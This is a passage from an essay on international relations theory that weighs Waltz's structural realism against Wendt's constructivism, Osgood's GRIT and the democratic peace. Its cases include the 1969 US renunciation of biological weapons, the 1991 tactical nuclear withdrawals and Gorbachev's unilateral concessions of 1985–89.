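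There were two superpowers in 1969 and still two when Biopreparat began its work, so a defender of Waltz can say that the Soviet response was to be expected. Each side had to guess what the other was doing, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. A state that gives up a weapon therefore gains little trust if its rival cannot see that it has done so. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better.

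However, the United States faced the same uncertainty about the Soviet Union and gave up biological weapons anyway. One explanation is that it did not need them, because it could answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* disputes part of this explanation, arguing that the claim that biological weapons had little military use was misleading, because secret American field trials had shown they could kill on a huge scale. The article suggests that American planners feared poorer countries would adopt germs as a cheap substitute for the atomic bomb, and that Nixon wanted to persuade those countries that such weapons were not worth the effort. It adds that he was also under heavy criticism for the use of herbicides in Vietnam.

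If the article is right, the United States resembled the actor in Schelling's model that is large enough to gain by cooperating alone. A country with a large nuclear arsenal benefits when others lack a cheap way to threaten it, whether or not its main rival cooperates. This would also explain why the United States suffered no obvious harm from Soviet cheating. The renunciation contributed to a treaty that most states have joined, but it did not stop the Soviet programme, which it might have been expected to influence most. It is impossible to know how much of that programme the Soviet Union would have built anyway, under pressure from the officers and scientists who stood to run it.

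### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are designed for use on a battlefield or at sea, and most have a short range. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had many thousands of them, and no treaty limited their number. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would give up most of its own.

According to Sokov and Potter (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, the United States pledged to eliminate all its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, a little over 2,000 artillery shells and missile warheads. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships and attack submarines, and cut its stock of nuclear gravity bombs by about two-thirds. On 5 October the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to eliminate nuclear artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and nuclear mines, and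 to take tactical weapons off ships. Yeltsin confirmed and somewhat extended these promises for Russia in January 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up.

The Soviet side had more to withdraw. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that the Soviet Union would destroy almost 75 per cent of its tactical warheads if it kept its word, but doubted that it could do so without American help. NTI, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, estimates that the two countries withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons from service. By comparison, they had needed nine years to negotiate the treaty on long-range weapons they signed in July 1991.

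The two sides could act quickly because neither insisted on a treaty, but without one the promises were not legally binding and nobody could verify them. NTI notes that this makes it difficult to establish how far the two countries complied. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* notes that Bush promised to keep the weapons off ships only under normal circumstances, so the United States could put them back in a crisis.

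Here a rival did answer restraint with restraint, on a very large scale. But the distribution of power had already changed. The communist governments of Eastern Europe had fallen in 1989, their military alliance with the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Soviet troops were going home. Many American tactical weapons were in Europe to stop a Soviet invasion that was no longer likely. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*, strategists outside the government had questioned the need for these weapons since 1989. On the structural reading, the cuts resulted from the Soviet Union's decline and are weak evidence of what restraint could have achieved between two equal and confident rivals.

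The National Security Archive (2016), which publishes declassified documents, gives more weight to the leaders. It describes how Bush took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier. By the time he did, Soviet concessions between 1985 and 1989 had made the two governments much less suspicious of each other. If those concessions made Bush's offer possible, the Soviet Union had acted first and the United States responded late.

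Domestic politics also affected the timing. Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and the CIA thought he responded quickly and broadly partly because he needed to show he was still in charge. In Washington, advisers said Bush wanted to lead the movement towards disarmament rather than appear to trail behind it.

Both governments also had reason to worry about warheads scattered across Soviet republics that were becoming independent. If Gorbachev already wanted to bring them under firmer control, Bush's speech gave him a way to withdraw the weapons without seeming to give in, and it did not have to change his aims. The situation would then have been closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation was perhaps even easier than in an assurance game, since each side had something to gain from withdrawing weapons even if the other did nothing.

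### Why three cases cannot settle the question

The three episodes differ in several ways at once.

| | Military value of what was given up | Could the rival check? | Had the distribution of power just changed? | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1906 | Some, though Britain kept its lead | Largely, but with a delay | Yes, after Russia's naval defeat | Went on building, then built faster |
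| United States, 1969 | Low, in the official view | Hardly at all | No | Signed a ban and secretly broke it |
| United States, 1991 | Low, after the changes in Eastern Europe | Only in part | Yes, as Soviet power declined | Made large cuts |

Three cases are too few to establish why restraint succeeds, because there are at least as many possible causes. The cases of 1969 and 1991 fit the claim that restraint succeeds only after a change in the distribution of power, but they fit equally well with the claim that it succeeds when the rival has a reforming leader, or when the rival wants to get rid of the same weapons. The two entries marked "yes" also describe different kinds of change, since the power that had declined was Russia in 1906 and the rival itself in 1991.

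Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restraint. If Britain had begun four battleships in 1906, Tirpitz might have asked for the same ships, or for more. Historians also remember these episodes partly because they were dramatic. A fair test would need a list of the occasions when states held back first, including small cuts that rivals ignored and hardly anyone wrote about, and of comparable occasions when they did not.

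The cases can still count against very strong claims. The Soviet reply of 1991 shows that a great power sometimes matches a rival's cuts without a treaty, inspections or a common government, while the Soviet germ programme shows that a rival may accept a rule in public and break it in secret. Both cases fit Waltz's view that structures only "shape and shove."

### Osgood's graduated steps

In a 1962 book, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a form of unilateral restraint that was meant not to depend on luck. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, and described it as an arms race in reverse, in which each side's conciliatory steps would encourage the other to take more.

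A state following GRIT announces that it intends to reduce tension, publicly describes a small step, and then takes it. It invites the rival to reciprocate but does not make the step conditional on that. The steps should be easy to verify and spread across different areas, so that the state does not weaken itself in any one of them. It may take several steps even if the rival does nothing. If the rival reciprocates, the next steps can carry more risk, and if the rival tries to take advantage, the state resists firmly but without escalating. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack.

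GRIT therefore responds to the penalty claim by limiting how much a state can lose before it finds out whether its rival is friendly. Britain's cuts of 1906 had some of GRIT's features, because the government announced them publicly and threatened to resume building. Nixon's renunciation lacked one of the most important features, because the Soviet Union could not verify that the Americans had kept their word.

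In *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals* (1978), the psychologists Lindskold and Collins tested the strategy in the laboratory. They had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a programmed opponent. In one version the opponent followed GRIT, stating its general intention, announcing its choices and retaliating to some extent when exploited. In another it made deceitful announcements and competed. In a third it played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. GRIT produced more cooperation than the alternatives, from both groups and individuals. The result for groups is useful because committees make many of a government's decisions.

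A related experiment suggests why the retaliation matters. The opponent first retaliated against the participants' penalties at different levels, then sent them honest promises to cooperate. Participants who had faced equal retaliation cooperated more at first than some of the others, but the difference faded. The researchers suspected that it faded because the opponent did nothing when a participant exploited its promises. Their explanation agrees with the older two-player experiments that Weber and Murnighan cite.

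The closest thing to a real trial began on 10 June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. By August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning all tests except those underground. Kennedy's step fits Osgood's description because it was public, limited and easy to reverse, and other countries could detect a test in the atmosphere from far away. But in the same speech he announced that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, so his restraint may have helped an agreement that was already on its way. An earlier pause had lasted from 1958 until September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks.

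*Working with the Adversary*, from the research organisation CNA, includes that pause among its three Cold War cases. It concludes that great powers are more likely to cooperate, and keep cooperating, to reduce nuclear risks when policymakers think about the long term, do not worry about which side gains more, and cheating is hard to conceal. The last condition fits the contrast between tests in the atmosphere, which anyone can detect, and germ laboratories, which can look innocent. But CNA also drew on only three cases, so its conclusions have the same weakness as any drawn from the episodes of 1906, 1969 and 1991.

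Statistical studies avoid this problem by looking at thousands of events. In *Three-Way Street*, Goldstein and Freeman examined about forty years of relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. They used records that score governments' reported actions towards each other by how cooperative or hostile they were, and tested whether friendlier behaviour by one country tended to precede friendlier behaviour by another. They found that the three powers reciprocated, and argued that a country could use this to bring about cooperation by moving first and then responding in kind. They saw Gorbachev's policy as a larger version of GRIT.

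The main alternative explanation is that governments carry on with what they were doing the month before, as large bureaucracies often do. In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), Goldstein and Freeman criticised earlier attempts to separate routine from reciprocity because they contained measurement errors and mostly ignored China. If the United States and the Soviet Union both became friendlier because each was worried about China, their behaviour would look like reciprocity even if neither was responding to the other. *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* later addressed a similar problem, examining whether cooperation between pairs of states came from their responses to each other or from the influence of great powers.

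Reciprocity may also be too weak to rely on. In *Great-Power Cooperation Under Conditions of Limited Reciprocity* (1995), Goldstein used the results of *Three-Way Street* to build a mathematical model of US-China relations in which a state cannot count on a full response to its initiatives. A country facing such a rival has to decide how many unanswered steps it can safely take.

These studies provide better evidence than three chosen episodes do that great powers respond to each other's behaviour. They also count against the view that a conciliatory step by one state never makes a difference. But their records include speeches, visits and trade deals as well as decisions about weapons. Returning a friendly speech carries almost no risk, but a government that matches a cut in its rival's forces may be left exposed if the rival has cheated.

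## Can actors change the structure from within?

A great power may return a friendly step without changing what it wants. Waltz took states' aims as given, as do the games described earlier. Wendt (1992) argued in *Anarchy is what states make of it* that how states treat one another also shapes what they want, and that a long history of interaction produced the competition Waltz attributed to anarchy. If so, states could in principle end that competition without creating a government above themselves.

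### How states could come to rely only on themselves

Alexander Wendt, an American political scientist, agreed that states compete and look after themselves, but he disagreed about why. Waltz defined structure by anarchy and the distribution of capabilities, but we cannot tell from these whether two states are friends or enemies. Canada and Cuba are both much weaker neighbours of the United States, but American military power means something very different to each. In *Constructing International Politics*, a reply to Mearsheimer, Wendt (1995) added that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than 5 North Korean ones. Explaining an arms race therefore requires knowing what states believe about one another, and Wendt wanted to include these shared beliefs in the definition of structure.

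With that addition, anarchy can take several forms. In a competitive system, each state counts another's gain as its own loss. In an individualistic system, states care about their own safety and are indifferent to how others fare. Cooperation is easier there, though each state is tempted to leave the work to the rest. Wendt classed both of these systems as self-help. In a cooperative system, each state treats the safety of all as its own responsibility, and self-help disappears even though there is still no government above the states.

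To show how self-help might arise, Wendt imagined two states meeting for the first time. Both want to survive and neither wants to conquer anything. A realist would advise each to assume the worst, because a mistake could be fatal. Wendt replied that people base most decisions on what is likely, and that society would be impossible if they always assumed the worst. If aliens contacted the Earth, governments would be on the alert but wait for the visitors' first move, if only to avoid making an enemy. One spaceship with a message of peace would call for a different response from a thousand ships that destroyed New York. Each exchange adds to what the two sides expect of each other. After enough threatening exchanges, each sees the other as an enemy and itself as a state that can rely on nobody else.

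On this view, known as constructivism, self-help is an institution, by which Wendt meant a fairly stable set of identities and interests that lasts only while people keep acting on it. The story of the first meeting shows that anarchy does not logically imply hostility, but not how real states became hostile. Wendt deliberately left out human nature and domestic politics, and he conceded that these might shape states' aims more than interactions between states do.

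The disagreement with Waltz stems from what Wendt had called the agent-structure problem in a 1987 article. People and organisations create society through their actions and are themselves formed by it. A theory that begins with the agents takes their aims for granted, while one that begins with the structure has trouble explaining how the structure arose or could change. Wendt thought Waltz had begun with the agents, because in Waltz's account self-regarding states exist first and form a system when they interact. Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Wendt proposed that neither agents nor structure comes first. For example, people can be professors and students only where people know what a university is, and universities last only while people keep acting in those roles.

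Fiammenghi (2018) borrows Wendt's title, *Anarchy is what states make of it*, for an article attacking him. It objects that workers and trade unions may make each other what they are, but a state acquires most of its character domestically. Fiammenghi grants that states become enemies or friends by dealing with one another, but considers this too obvious to count against Waltz.

### One predator and a hundred pacifists

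Wendt accepted the realist argument that some states become aggressive, because of their leaders, their politics or injuries they have suffered, and that the others must then arm or risk destruction. Wendt wrote that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists because anarchy provides no guarantees." The argument is strong because it requires only one aggressive state. It also supports the penalty claim, since a state that disarms beside an aggressor will suffer for it.

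However, Wendt denied that the mere possibility of an aggressor forces states to compete. He thought the damage an actual aggressor does depends on when it appears. If states already regard an attack on one as an attack on all, they will join forces against it, and it will lose unless it is stronger than all of them together. If they already distrust one another, they will join forces late or not at all.

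Wendt also thought that reassurance might reform a state whose aggression came from past mistreatment, and he named Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union as possible cases. Germany is an awkward example for him, because Britain and France tried to satisfy Hitler at Munich in 1938 and he still went on to attack his neighbours. Even if past mistreatment helps to explain a state's aggression, treating it better may come too late to change its behaviour.

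Wendt gave two reasons why a system that states have created through their own practice may still resist change. First, each state faces the system as a given. Self-help rewards competition and punishes altruism, so a state that behaves differently may not last long enough for others to follow it. Second, governments have an interest in keeping their existing roles, because doing so reduces uncertainty and avoids breaking commitments to voters and allies. Wendt expected the United States, for example, to defend its role as leader of the struggle against communism more stubbornly than its role as a promoter of human rights.

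Wendt recognised that a realist could accept his account of how self-help began and still hold that it is almost impossible to undo. Similarly, a depositor who understands a bank run usually can't stop it.

Wendt later wrote in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999) that a system of 200 states will not change if only two of them come to see others as friends, unless perhaps those two are its only superpowers, in which case others may follow. Identity changes must become common enough to cross a threshold, much as in Granovetter's model of protest. Wendt admitted that he had not explained how these changes spread. His exception for superpowers resembles Waltz's view that the great powers set the conditions for everyone else.

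### Four stages of deliberate change

States may slowly come to care about one another as a by-product of working together for selfish reasons. Wendt suggested that four decades of cooperation might have done this in Western Europe, so that the states of 1990 were no longer those of 1950. But bitter rivals trust each other too little to begin. For them he described a deliberate route, which a state can take only if it faces a situation that its old idea of itself cannot handle, and if the expected costs of changing its role are no greater than the rewards. The route has four stages:

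1. Agreement about old commitments breaks down. In the Soviet Union, the commitment was to Lenin's doctrine that capitalist and socialist states must come into conflict.
2. Leaders re-examine their ideas about themselves and their rival, and ask how their own conduct has kept the rivalry going.
3. The state acts differently. It treats the rival as though it were already a partner, and makes concessions so large that the rival finds it hard to go on seeing a threat.
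4. The rival reciprocates, which encourages further steps, until both sides come to see their safety as shared.

A government can go through the first three stages alone, but the fourth depends on the other side. Wendt wrote that without reciprocation, the new conduct would leave the state open to exploitation and "quickly wither on the vine." His third stage resembles Osgood's GRIT, since both begin with unilateral steps, but he hoped to change the rival's idea of what it was and what it wanted as well as reduce tension.

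In his 1999 book, Wendt put more weight on what he called self-binding, in which a state makes visible sacrifices without expecting any particular return. The sacrifice has to be real, such as giving up a weapon or leaving occupied land, because a gesture that gives up little may look self-serving. Self-binding can begin where ordinary reciprocity can't, such as when the stronger side sees little reason to respond to a weaker one. But Wendt thought it would be hard to keep up if others never responded, and that it made sense only for a state that did not expect to suffer badly. A government may first have to lower its estimate of the threat, perhaps by realising that it needs only enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack, not as many as its rival has.

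Neither Wendt nor Waltz believed that one state could end a rivalry on its own, but they disagreed about whether one state could start a process that changes what the other wants.

### What the Soviet Union did from 1985 to 1989

Wendt's main example was Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in March 1985. Gorbachev called his foreign policy "new thinking". He rejected the belief that conflict with capitalist states was inevitable and accepted that Soviet conduct had helped sustain the Cold War. His government spoke of taking away the West's excuse for fearing the Soviet Union.

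| Soviet step | What the Soviet Union gave up | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, August 1985 to February 1987 | All nuclear tests | Continued testing |
| Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed December 1987 | 1,846 missiles | Gave up 846 missiles |
| Cuts announced in December 1988 | 500,000 troops and, in Europe, 10,000 tanks | Proposed limits for both sides in May 1989 |

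The moratorium began on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. Gorbachev extended it several times and urged the United States to join. American officials dismissed it as propaganda, noting that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. The United States carried out more than twenty tests while the moratorium lasted. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after nearly nineteen months. This fits Wendt's fourth stage, in which new conduct does not last if it brings no response, but Waltz would also have expected it.

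The treaty of 8 December 1987 abolished American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. President Ronald Reagan had proposed something close to this in 1981, when the Soviet Union had many such missiles in place and the United States was only preparing to deploy its own in Europe. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that any agreement also restrict American research on missile defence. The Soviet Union then accepted inspections on its territory and destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The Soviet Union made most of the concessions, but it did so in a negotiated exchange, not as unilateral restraint.

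On 7 December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops, or about a tenth, within two years, regardless of what other states did. It would withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband them. The withdrawal would include 50,000 troops, 5,000 tanks, and units trained to cross rivers under fire. By Jervis's reasoning, giving up tanks and river-crossing units shows that a state wants only safety, because an army needs them most when it attacks.

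American views changed before the distribution of power did. In May 1988 Reagan, who had once called the Soviet Union an evil empire, said in Moscow that he had been speaking of another era. His successor, George H. W. Bush, was more cautious and spent several months reviewing policy. In May 1989 Bush proposed limiting each superpower to about 275,000 troops in Europe, which would have required the Soviet Union to withdraw far more troops than the United States. That autumn Soviet troops stayed in their barracks while the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell. Bush announced his nuclear initiative only after these events, in 1991.

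The order of events supports Wendt up to a point. Soviet conduct changed first, and American officials gradually revised their view of Soviet aims while there were still two superpowers. But the West conceded much less than the Soviet Union did, and it is doubtful whether the United States changed its idea of itself, as Wendt's fourth stage requires. It may only have noticed that its rival had become less dangerous.

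### Why did Soviet policy change?

One answer is that Gorbachev and his advisers had come to hold different ideas. Wendt argued that another leader might have responded to decline more aggressively, and that Gorbachev had the courage to see how Soviet practices kept the Cold War going. This explains why the policy changed so much when the leader did, but it requires an account of the new ideas. Kubálková (2001), in *The Tale of Two Constructivisms at the Cold War's End*, found that Western experts had never agreed on what this "new thinking" was. One listed six principles, another four and a third about seven. Kubálková, who was educated in communist Prague and belongs to a different branch of constructivism, thinks Wendt's branch misunderstood new thinking. Wendt himself was unsure how far new thinking was a conscious policy and how far Gorbachev improvised.

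Brooks and Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, put more weight on economic pressure. They argued that Soviet decline was steeper and began earlier than scholars had thought, that isolation from international production was hurting the Soviet Union more and more, and that its commitments abroad had far outgrown its means. The historian Robert English replied that the reformers acted from conviction, and that much of the old leadership would have been content to muddle through.

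Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, replied that they had claimed only that decline made retrenchment the most likely response, not that it made retrenchment inevitable. They pointed out that English agreed with them that Gorbachev found economic necessity the best argument for persuading colleagues who did not share his ideas. Hardliners objected to particular concessions, such as including the Oka missile in the 1987 treaty, but they had no general alternative. Brooks and Wohlforth also doubted that Gorbachev meant to give up Eastern Europe, and thought he would gladly have kept it if its citizens had not overthrown their governments.

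Economic pressure explains the troop cuts better than the test moratorium, which is unlikely to have saved much money. It also doesn't explain why a declining power would announce a new world order instead of cutting its costs quietly. Larson and Shevchenko (2003), in *Shortcut to Greatness*, suggest that Soviet leaders wanted status. According to social identity theory, people want their group to be distinctive and well regarded, and a group that ranks low by one measure may look for another. The Soviet Union was losing the economic and military competition, but it could still be great if it led the world towards new principles. On this account, Gorbachev's aims were less selfless than his speeches suggested, though showing restraint was still a way to achieve greatness by the new measure.

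These explanations concern why the Soviet Union acted, but the political scientist Andrew Kydd asked why the United States came to trust it. In his model, published in 2000, each state knows its own aims but is unsure of its rival's. A trustworthy state prefers to cooperate if the other does, as in an assurance game, while an untrustworthy one would rather exploit the other, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A trustworthy state can show that it is trustworthy through a costly signal, a step that an untrustworthy state would be reluctant to take. Kydd argued that the missile treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the troop cuts reassured the United States in this way.

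Suppose, for illustration, that American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that the Soviet Union is trustworthy, and that a trustworthy one would take a given step nine times in ten. If they see the step, their conclusion should depend on how likely an untrustworthy Soviet Union was to take it too.

| Kind of step | Chance that an untrustworthy state takes it | Belief that the state is trustworthy, after the step |
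|---|---|---|
| A cheap gesture | 80% | 33% |
| A costly concession | 10% | 79% |
| The same concession by a state that badly needs to save money | 60% | 39% |

The easy gesture barely changes American officials' minds, and they may have seen the test moratorium as that kind of gesture. The last row shows that the explanations based on decline and on costly signals partly conflict, because the more the Soviet Union needed to cut its forces for economic reasons, the less the cuts revealed about its intentions. But a state that only wanted to save money didn't need to withdraw its offensive forces first or let in foreign inspectors, so these steps should have reassured American officials even if they knew how badly the Soviet economy was doing.

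Waltz thought all of this fitted his theory. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, he described the men who began the reforms as old party officials trying to repair the economy so that the Soviet Union could keep its place in the world. In 1988 he had written that the Cold War would last as long as the structure of postwar politics did, and he later claimed that it had ended only when bipolarity disappeared.

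Whether Waltz's claim holds depends on when one thinks the Cold War ended. If it ended when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, he was right almost by definition, since a conflict between two superpowers cannot outlast one of them. If it ended when the two governments stopped treating each other as enemies, most of the change came before the structure changed. Waltz could reply that Soviet power was already declining by then, but that was a gradual shift within bipolarity, and his prediction was about the end of bipolarity.

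In a related criticism, Kubálková argues that neorealists have one picture of the world before the Soviet collapse and another after it, with nothing to connect them. They would have expected a declining power to look for allies and try to recover its strength, but the Soviet Union let its allies go.

These explanations answer different questions, so several of them can be true at once. Economic decline best explains why the Soviet Union wanted to reduce its commitments. Ideas and the search for status help explain why it did so by seeking partnership with the West, and the signals Kydd described explain why the West eventually believed it. Wendt's theory has a real but smaller role, because the process he described began after a change in relative power had made the old policy too expensive.

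### Can peaceful states trust one another?

Even if a state sincerely becomes peaceful, its rivals can't be certain of its leaders' intentions, and its next government may be different. Copeland (2000), in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*, argued that Wendt had neglected this uncertainty. According to an essay on E-International Relations, Copeland thought uncertainty could be enough to make states fight even if they all wanted only to be safe. The essay adds that constructivism makes the problem worse, because if identities can change, a friendly state can become hostile, perhaps for domestic reasons that other states neither see nor influence.

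Fiammenghi reached a similar conclusion by rereading Waltz. Wendt had accused Waltz of assuming, without saying so, that all states are selfish. Fiammenghi answered that Waltz needed only a much weaker condition, that competition continues unless all or almost all states become permanently peaceful. A state may have its own ideals, but it has to deal with the others as they are. A democracy that fears a powerful neighbour may therefore ally with a dictatorship it despises.

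Fiammenghi also disputes Wendt's account of European history. In his 1999 book, Wendt described European states since 1648 as rivals that mostly accepted one another's right to exist, and treated Napoleon and Hitler as temporary exceptions. Fiammenghi adds the wars of Louis XIV, the partitions of Poland and the First World War to the exceptions, and points out that those under Napoleon and Hitler were temporary only because other states defeated them. In Fiammenghi's view, Wendt himself accepted Waltz's position in 2003, when he argued that the world would remain unstable until it had a single state.

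Wendt granted that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, but answered that people are never certain of their safety within a country either, and that "possibility is not probability." A professor walking to class might be attacked but does not go armed. The Bahamas cannot stop the United States from invading, but Wendt observed that its government would be irrational to plan as if an invasion were coming. States learn that another state is unlikely to attack by watching it follow the rules for many years, seeing how it settles disputes at home, or seeing it make real sacrifices to bind itself.

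Both sides are partly right, because what a state should do depends on both how bad an attack would be and how likely it is. Suppose effective defences against a neighbour cost 2 a year and a successful attack would cause a loss of 100. The defences are then worth buying only if the yearly chance of an attack is above 2 per cent. If the loss would be 10,000, because the state would cease to exist, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent. Wendt can explain why Canada does not fortify its border with the United States, since the chance of an attack is tiny and fortifications would not stop one anyway. Copeland can explain why two rivals with large armies remain wary long after relations improve. Wendt would add that defences may themselves raise the chance of an attack because of the security dilemma.

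Wendt's examples of self-binding included Ukraine's decision to give up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders. The example looks much less encouraging now that Russia has seized Crimea, in 2014, and invaded the rest of the country, in 2022. Ukraine might not have been able to keep or use the weapons, so nobody can say that they would have prevented the war. But the contrast with Gorbachev supports Wendt's condition that self-binding makes sense only for a state that does not expect to suffer badly. Wendt agreed with Mearsheimer that the Soviet nuclear arsenal had given Gorbachev a margin of safety. Gorbachev could withdraw tanks and troops and still deter an attack if he had misjudged the West, whereas Ukraine had no comparable protection against Russia.

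## Do differences among states change outcomes after all?

Gorbachev's reforms changed one very large state, but a single case can't show how much such changes usually matter, so political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of states over two centuries. Their results bear on whether the character of two states affects how they treat each other, and on the separate question of whether changing a few states alters the amount of war or domination in the whole system. Waltz could accept that character matters within pairs, since he never denied that some neighbours get on better than others. His argument about reforming particular actors depends on the answer for the whole system.

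### Would contented states have anything to fear?

In *Neorealism's Status-Quo Bias* (1996), Randall Schweller disputed Waltz's claim that states that want only to be safe will still compete. If every state wanted only to keep what it had, and every state knew this, none would have a reason to arm. Schweller concluded that the competition Waltz described depends on states that want more than they have, which Waltz's assumptions left out.

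A defender of Waltz can answer, as Copeland answered Wendt, that suspicion is enough to cause conflict. Andrew Kydd's *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) argues that such suspicion usually does not last, because peaceful states can show that they are peaceful. Others can judge a state by its ideology, its treatment of ethnic and religious minorities, its treatment of weak neighbours, and the forces it builds. An aggressor could imitate a peaceful state in all of these, but only by giving up much of what it wanted. Democracies argue about policy in public, which makes their intentions easier to judge. On Kydd's account, when states fight, at least one of them usually wants more than security.

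Charles Glaser allowed for more doubt about a rival's motives. In *Realists as Optimists* (1994–95), he argued that competing is not always the best policy for a state that has to look after itself, because it may lose an arms race and because frightening a rival makes that rival more dangerous. How much doubt a state can tolerate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the payoffs of an assurance game are amounts and not just ranks. Against a peaceful rival that holds back, restraint brings 4 and arming 3. Against a hostile rival that arms, restraint brings 1 and arming 2. Restraint is then better if the chance that the rival is peaceful is above 50 per cent. If a hostile rival would conquer a state that held back, so that the 1 becomes −10, the chance has to be above 92 per cent. If good defences limit the damage, so that the 1 becomes 1.8, about 17 per cent is enough. The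 best policy differs among these cases even though none of them has a government above the states.

Andrew Moravcsik put still more weight on what states want. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), he argued that governments represent particular groups at home, and that these groups determine what a state is willing to fight or bargain for. On this view, power matters mainly where states want incompatible things. Moravcsik denied that his theory was reductionist, since the pattern of what other states want limits each state as much as the distribution of capabilities does. A government that favours free trade, for example, gets little of it if its partners' governments answer to protected industries. In his theory, then, a reformed state gets a better outcome only if its new aims fit those of the states it deals with.

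Structural theorists reply that intentions are hard to read and can change. Waltz wrote that a state without a higher authority to protect it "cannot be sure that today's friend will not be tomorrow's enemy." He mentioned the Weimar Republic, the German democracy that gave way to Hitler after fourteen years. Outsiders also misjudge what a state is currently like. Before the First World War, some American scholars regarded imperial Germany as a model of a modern democratic state, with honest elections, competing parties and a free press. After war broke out in August 1914, the French, British and Americans decided that it had not been the right kind of democracy.

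This is a good answer to Schweller's imaginary world, in which every state knows the others' aims, but a weaker one to Glaser, who never assumed certainty. Whether the danger is usually large enough to justify arming is partly an empirical question.

### Peace between democracies

Scholars have studied democracy more than any other attribute of states. Democracy Action Lab's *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University, traces the modern research to Dean Babst, who in 1964 examined a list of 116 major wars from 1789 to 1941 and found none between independent countries with elected governments. Later researchers recorded every state's type of government in every year, matched the states in pairs, and compared how often different kinds of pairs fought. Most also found that democracies rarely or never go to war with each other.

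Nobody can assign governments to countries at random, so a third factor, called a confounder, may produce both democracy and peace. For example, Erik Gartzke argued in 2007 that economic development, open financial markets and shared capitalist interests explain why advanced states rarely fight. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated how strong a confounder would have to be to explain the link between democracy and peace.

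Statisticians had asked the same question about smoking in the 1950s. Smokers were about nine times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. If smoking were harmless and a hidden trait caused both smoking and lung cancer, that trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a trait. To explain away the link between democracy and conflict, a hidden trait would have to be forty-seven times more common in pairs of democracies than in other pairs. Imai and Lo concluded that this link is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer.

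The figure of forty-seven measures how hard the link is to explain away, not how much safer adopting democracy makes a country. The link is also less steady over short periods. In their appendix, Imai and Lo repeated the analysis decade by decade with Gartzke's economic factors. Financial openness was strong enough to explain the link in one case, for militarised disputes in the 1980s under one of two measures of democracy. (A militarised dispute is a threat, display or use of force, usually short of war.) Under the other measure, deadly disputes in that decade showed no link with democracy.

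In 2000, Waltz replied to the democratic peace argument partly by saying that such statistics measure the wrong things. Powerful states often get what they want without a war, and Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States in the twentieth were both powerful and democratic. The United States helped to bring down Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile, without openly using force, so the episode is not counted as a war between democracies. Waltz also drew on Christopher Layne, who had studied four crises in which democracies came close to fighting. In one, in 1898, British and French forces confronted each other at Fashoda, in Sudan. Waltz thought the two governments could hardly fight each other with Germany nearby, regardless of how they viewed each other's political systems.

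He also objected that the thesis is almost impossible to disprove, because a democracy at war tends to decide that its enemy is not really a democracy. This is a serious problem for John Owen's version of the thesis, in which peace depends on whether two countries perceive each other as liberal, but less so for studies that score all governments by the same rules. Waltz's point about Chile applies to both, because a record of wars and military threats leaves out most secret interference.

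McDonald (2015), in *Great Powers, Hierarchy, and Endogenous Regimes*, proposed that the great powers are the confounder in the link between democracy and peace. He argued that the apparent peace among democracies emerged only after the First World War, as a by-product of the great powers' settlements. These settlements created new states, changed which states led and which followed, and influenced how states were governed. After 1945, for example, the United States occupied Japan and part of Germany, promoted democracy in both, and later protected them. Two countries in this position may be at peace because they have the same protector.

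McDonald reported that the statistical link between democracy and peace varies greatly from one great-power order to another, and that it breaks down when researchers change the research design in ways his theory suggests. Six years later, Imai and Lo wrote that to explain the link away, critics would need a far more powerful confounder than any in the literature. Their calculation cannot entirely settle the disagreement, because it measures how robust the link is in a given set of data, while McDonald also disputes how researchers should set up the comparison.

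If McDonald is right, Waltz is only partly supported. The cause lies with the great powers, where Waltz would look for it, rather than with ordinary states. But what those powers are like matters a great deal, because the Soviet Union promoted communist governments among the states it led and the United States often promoted democratic ones.

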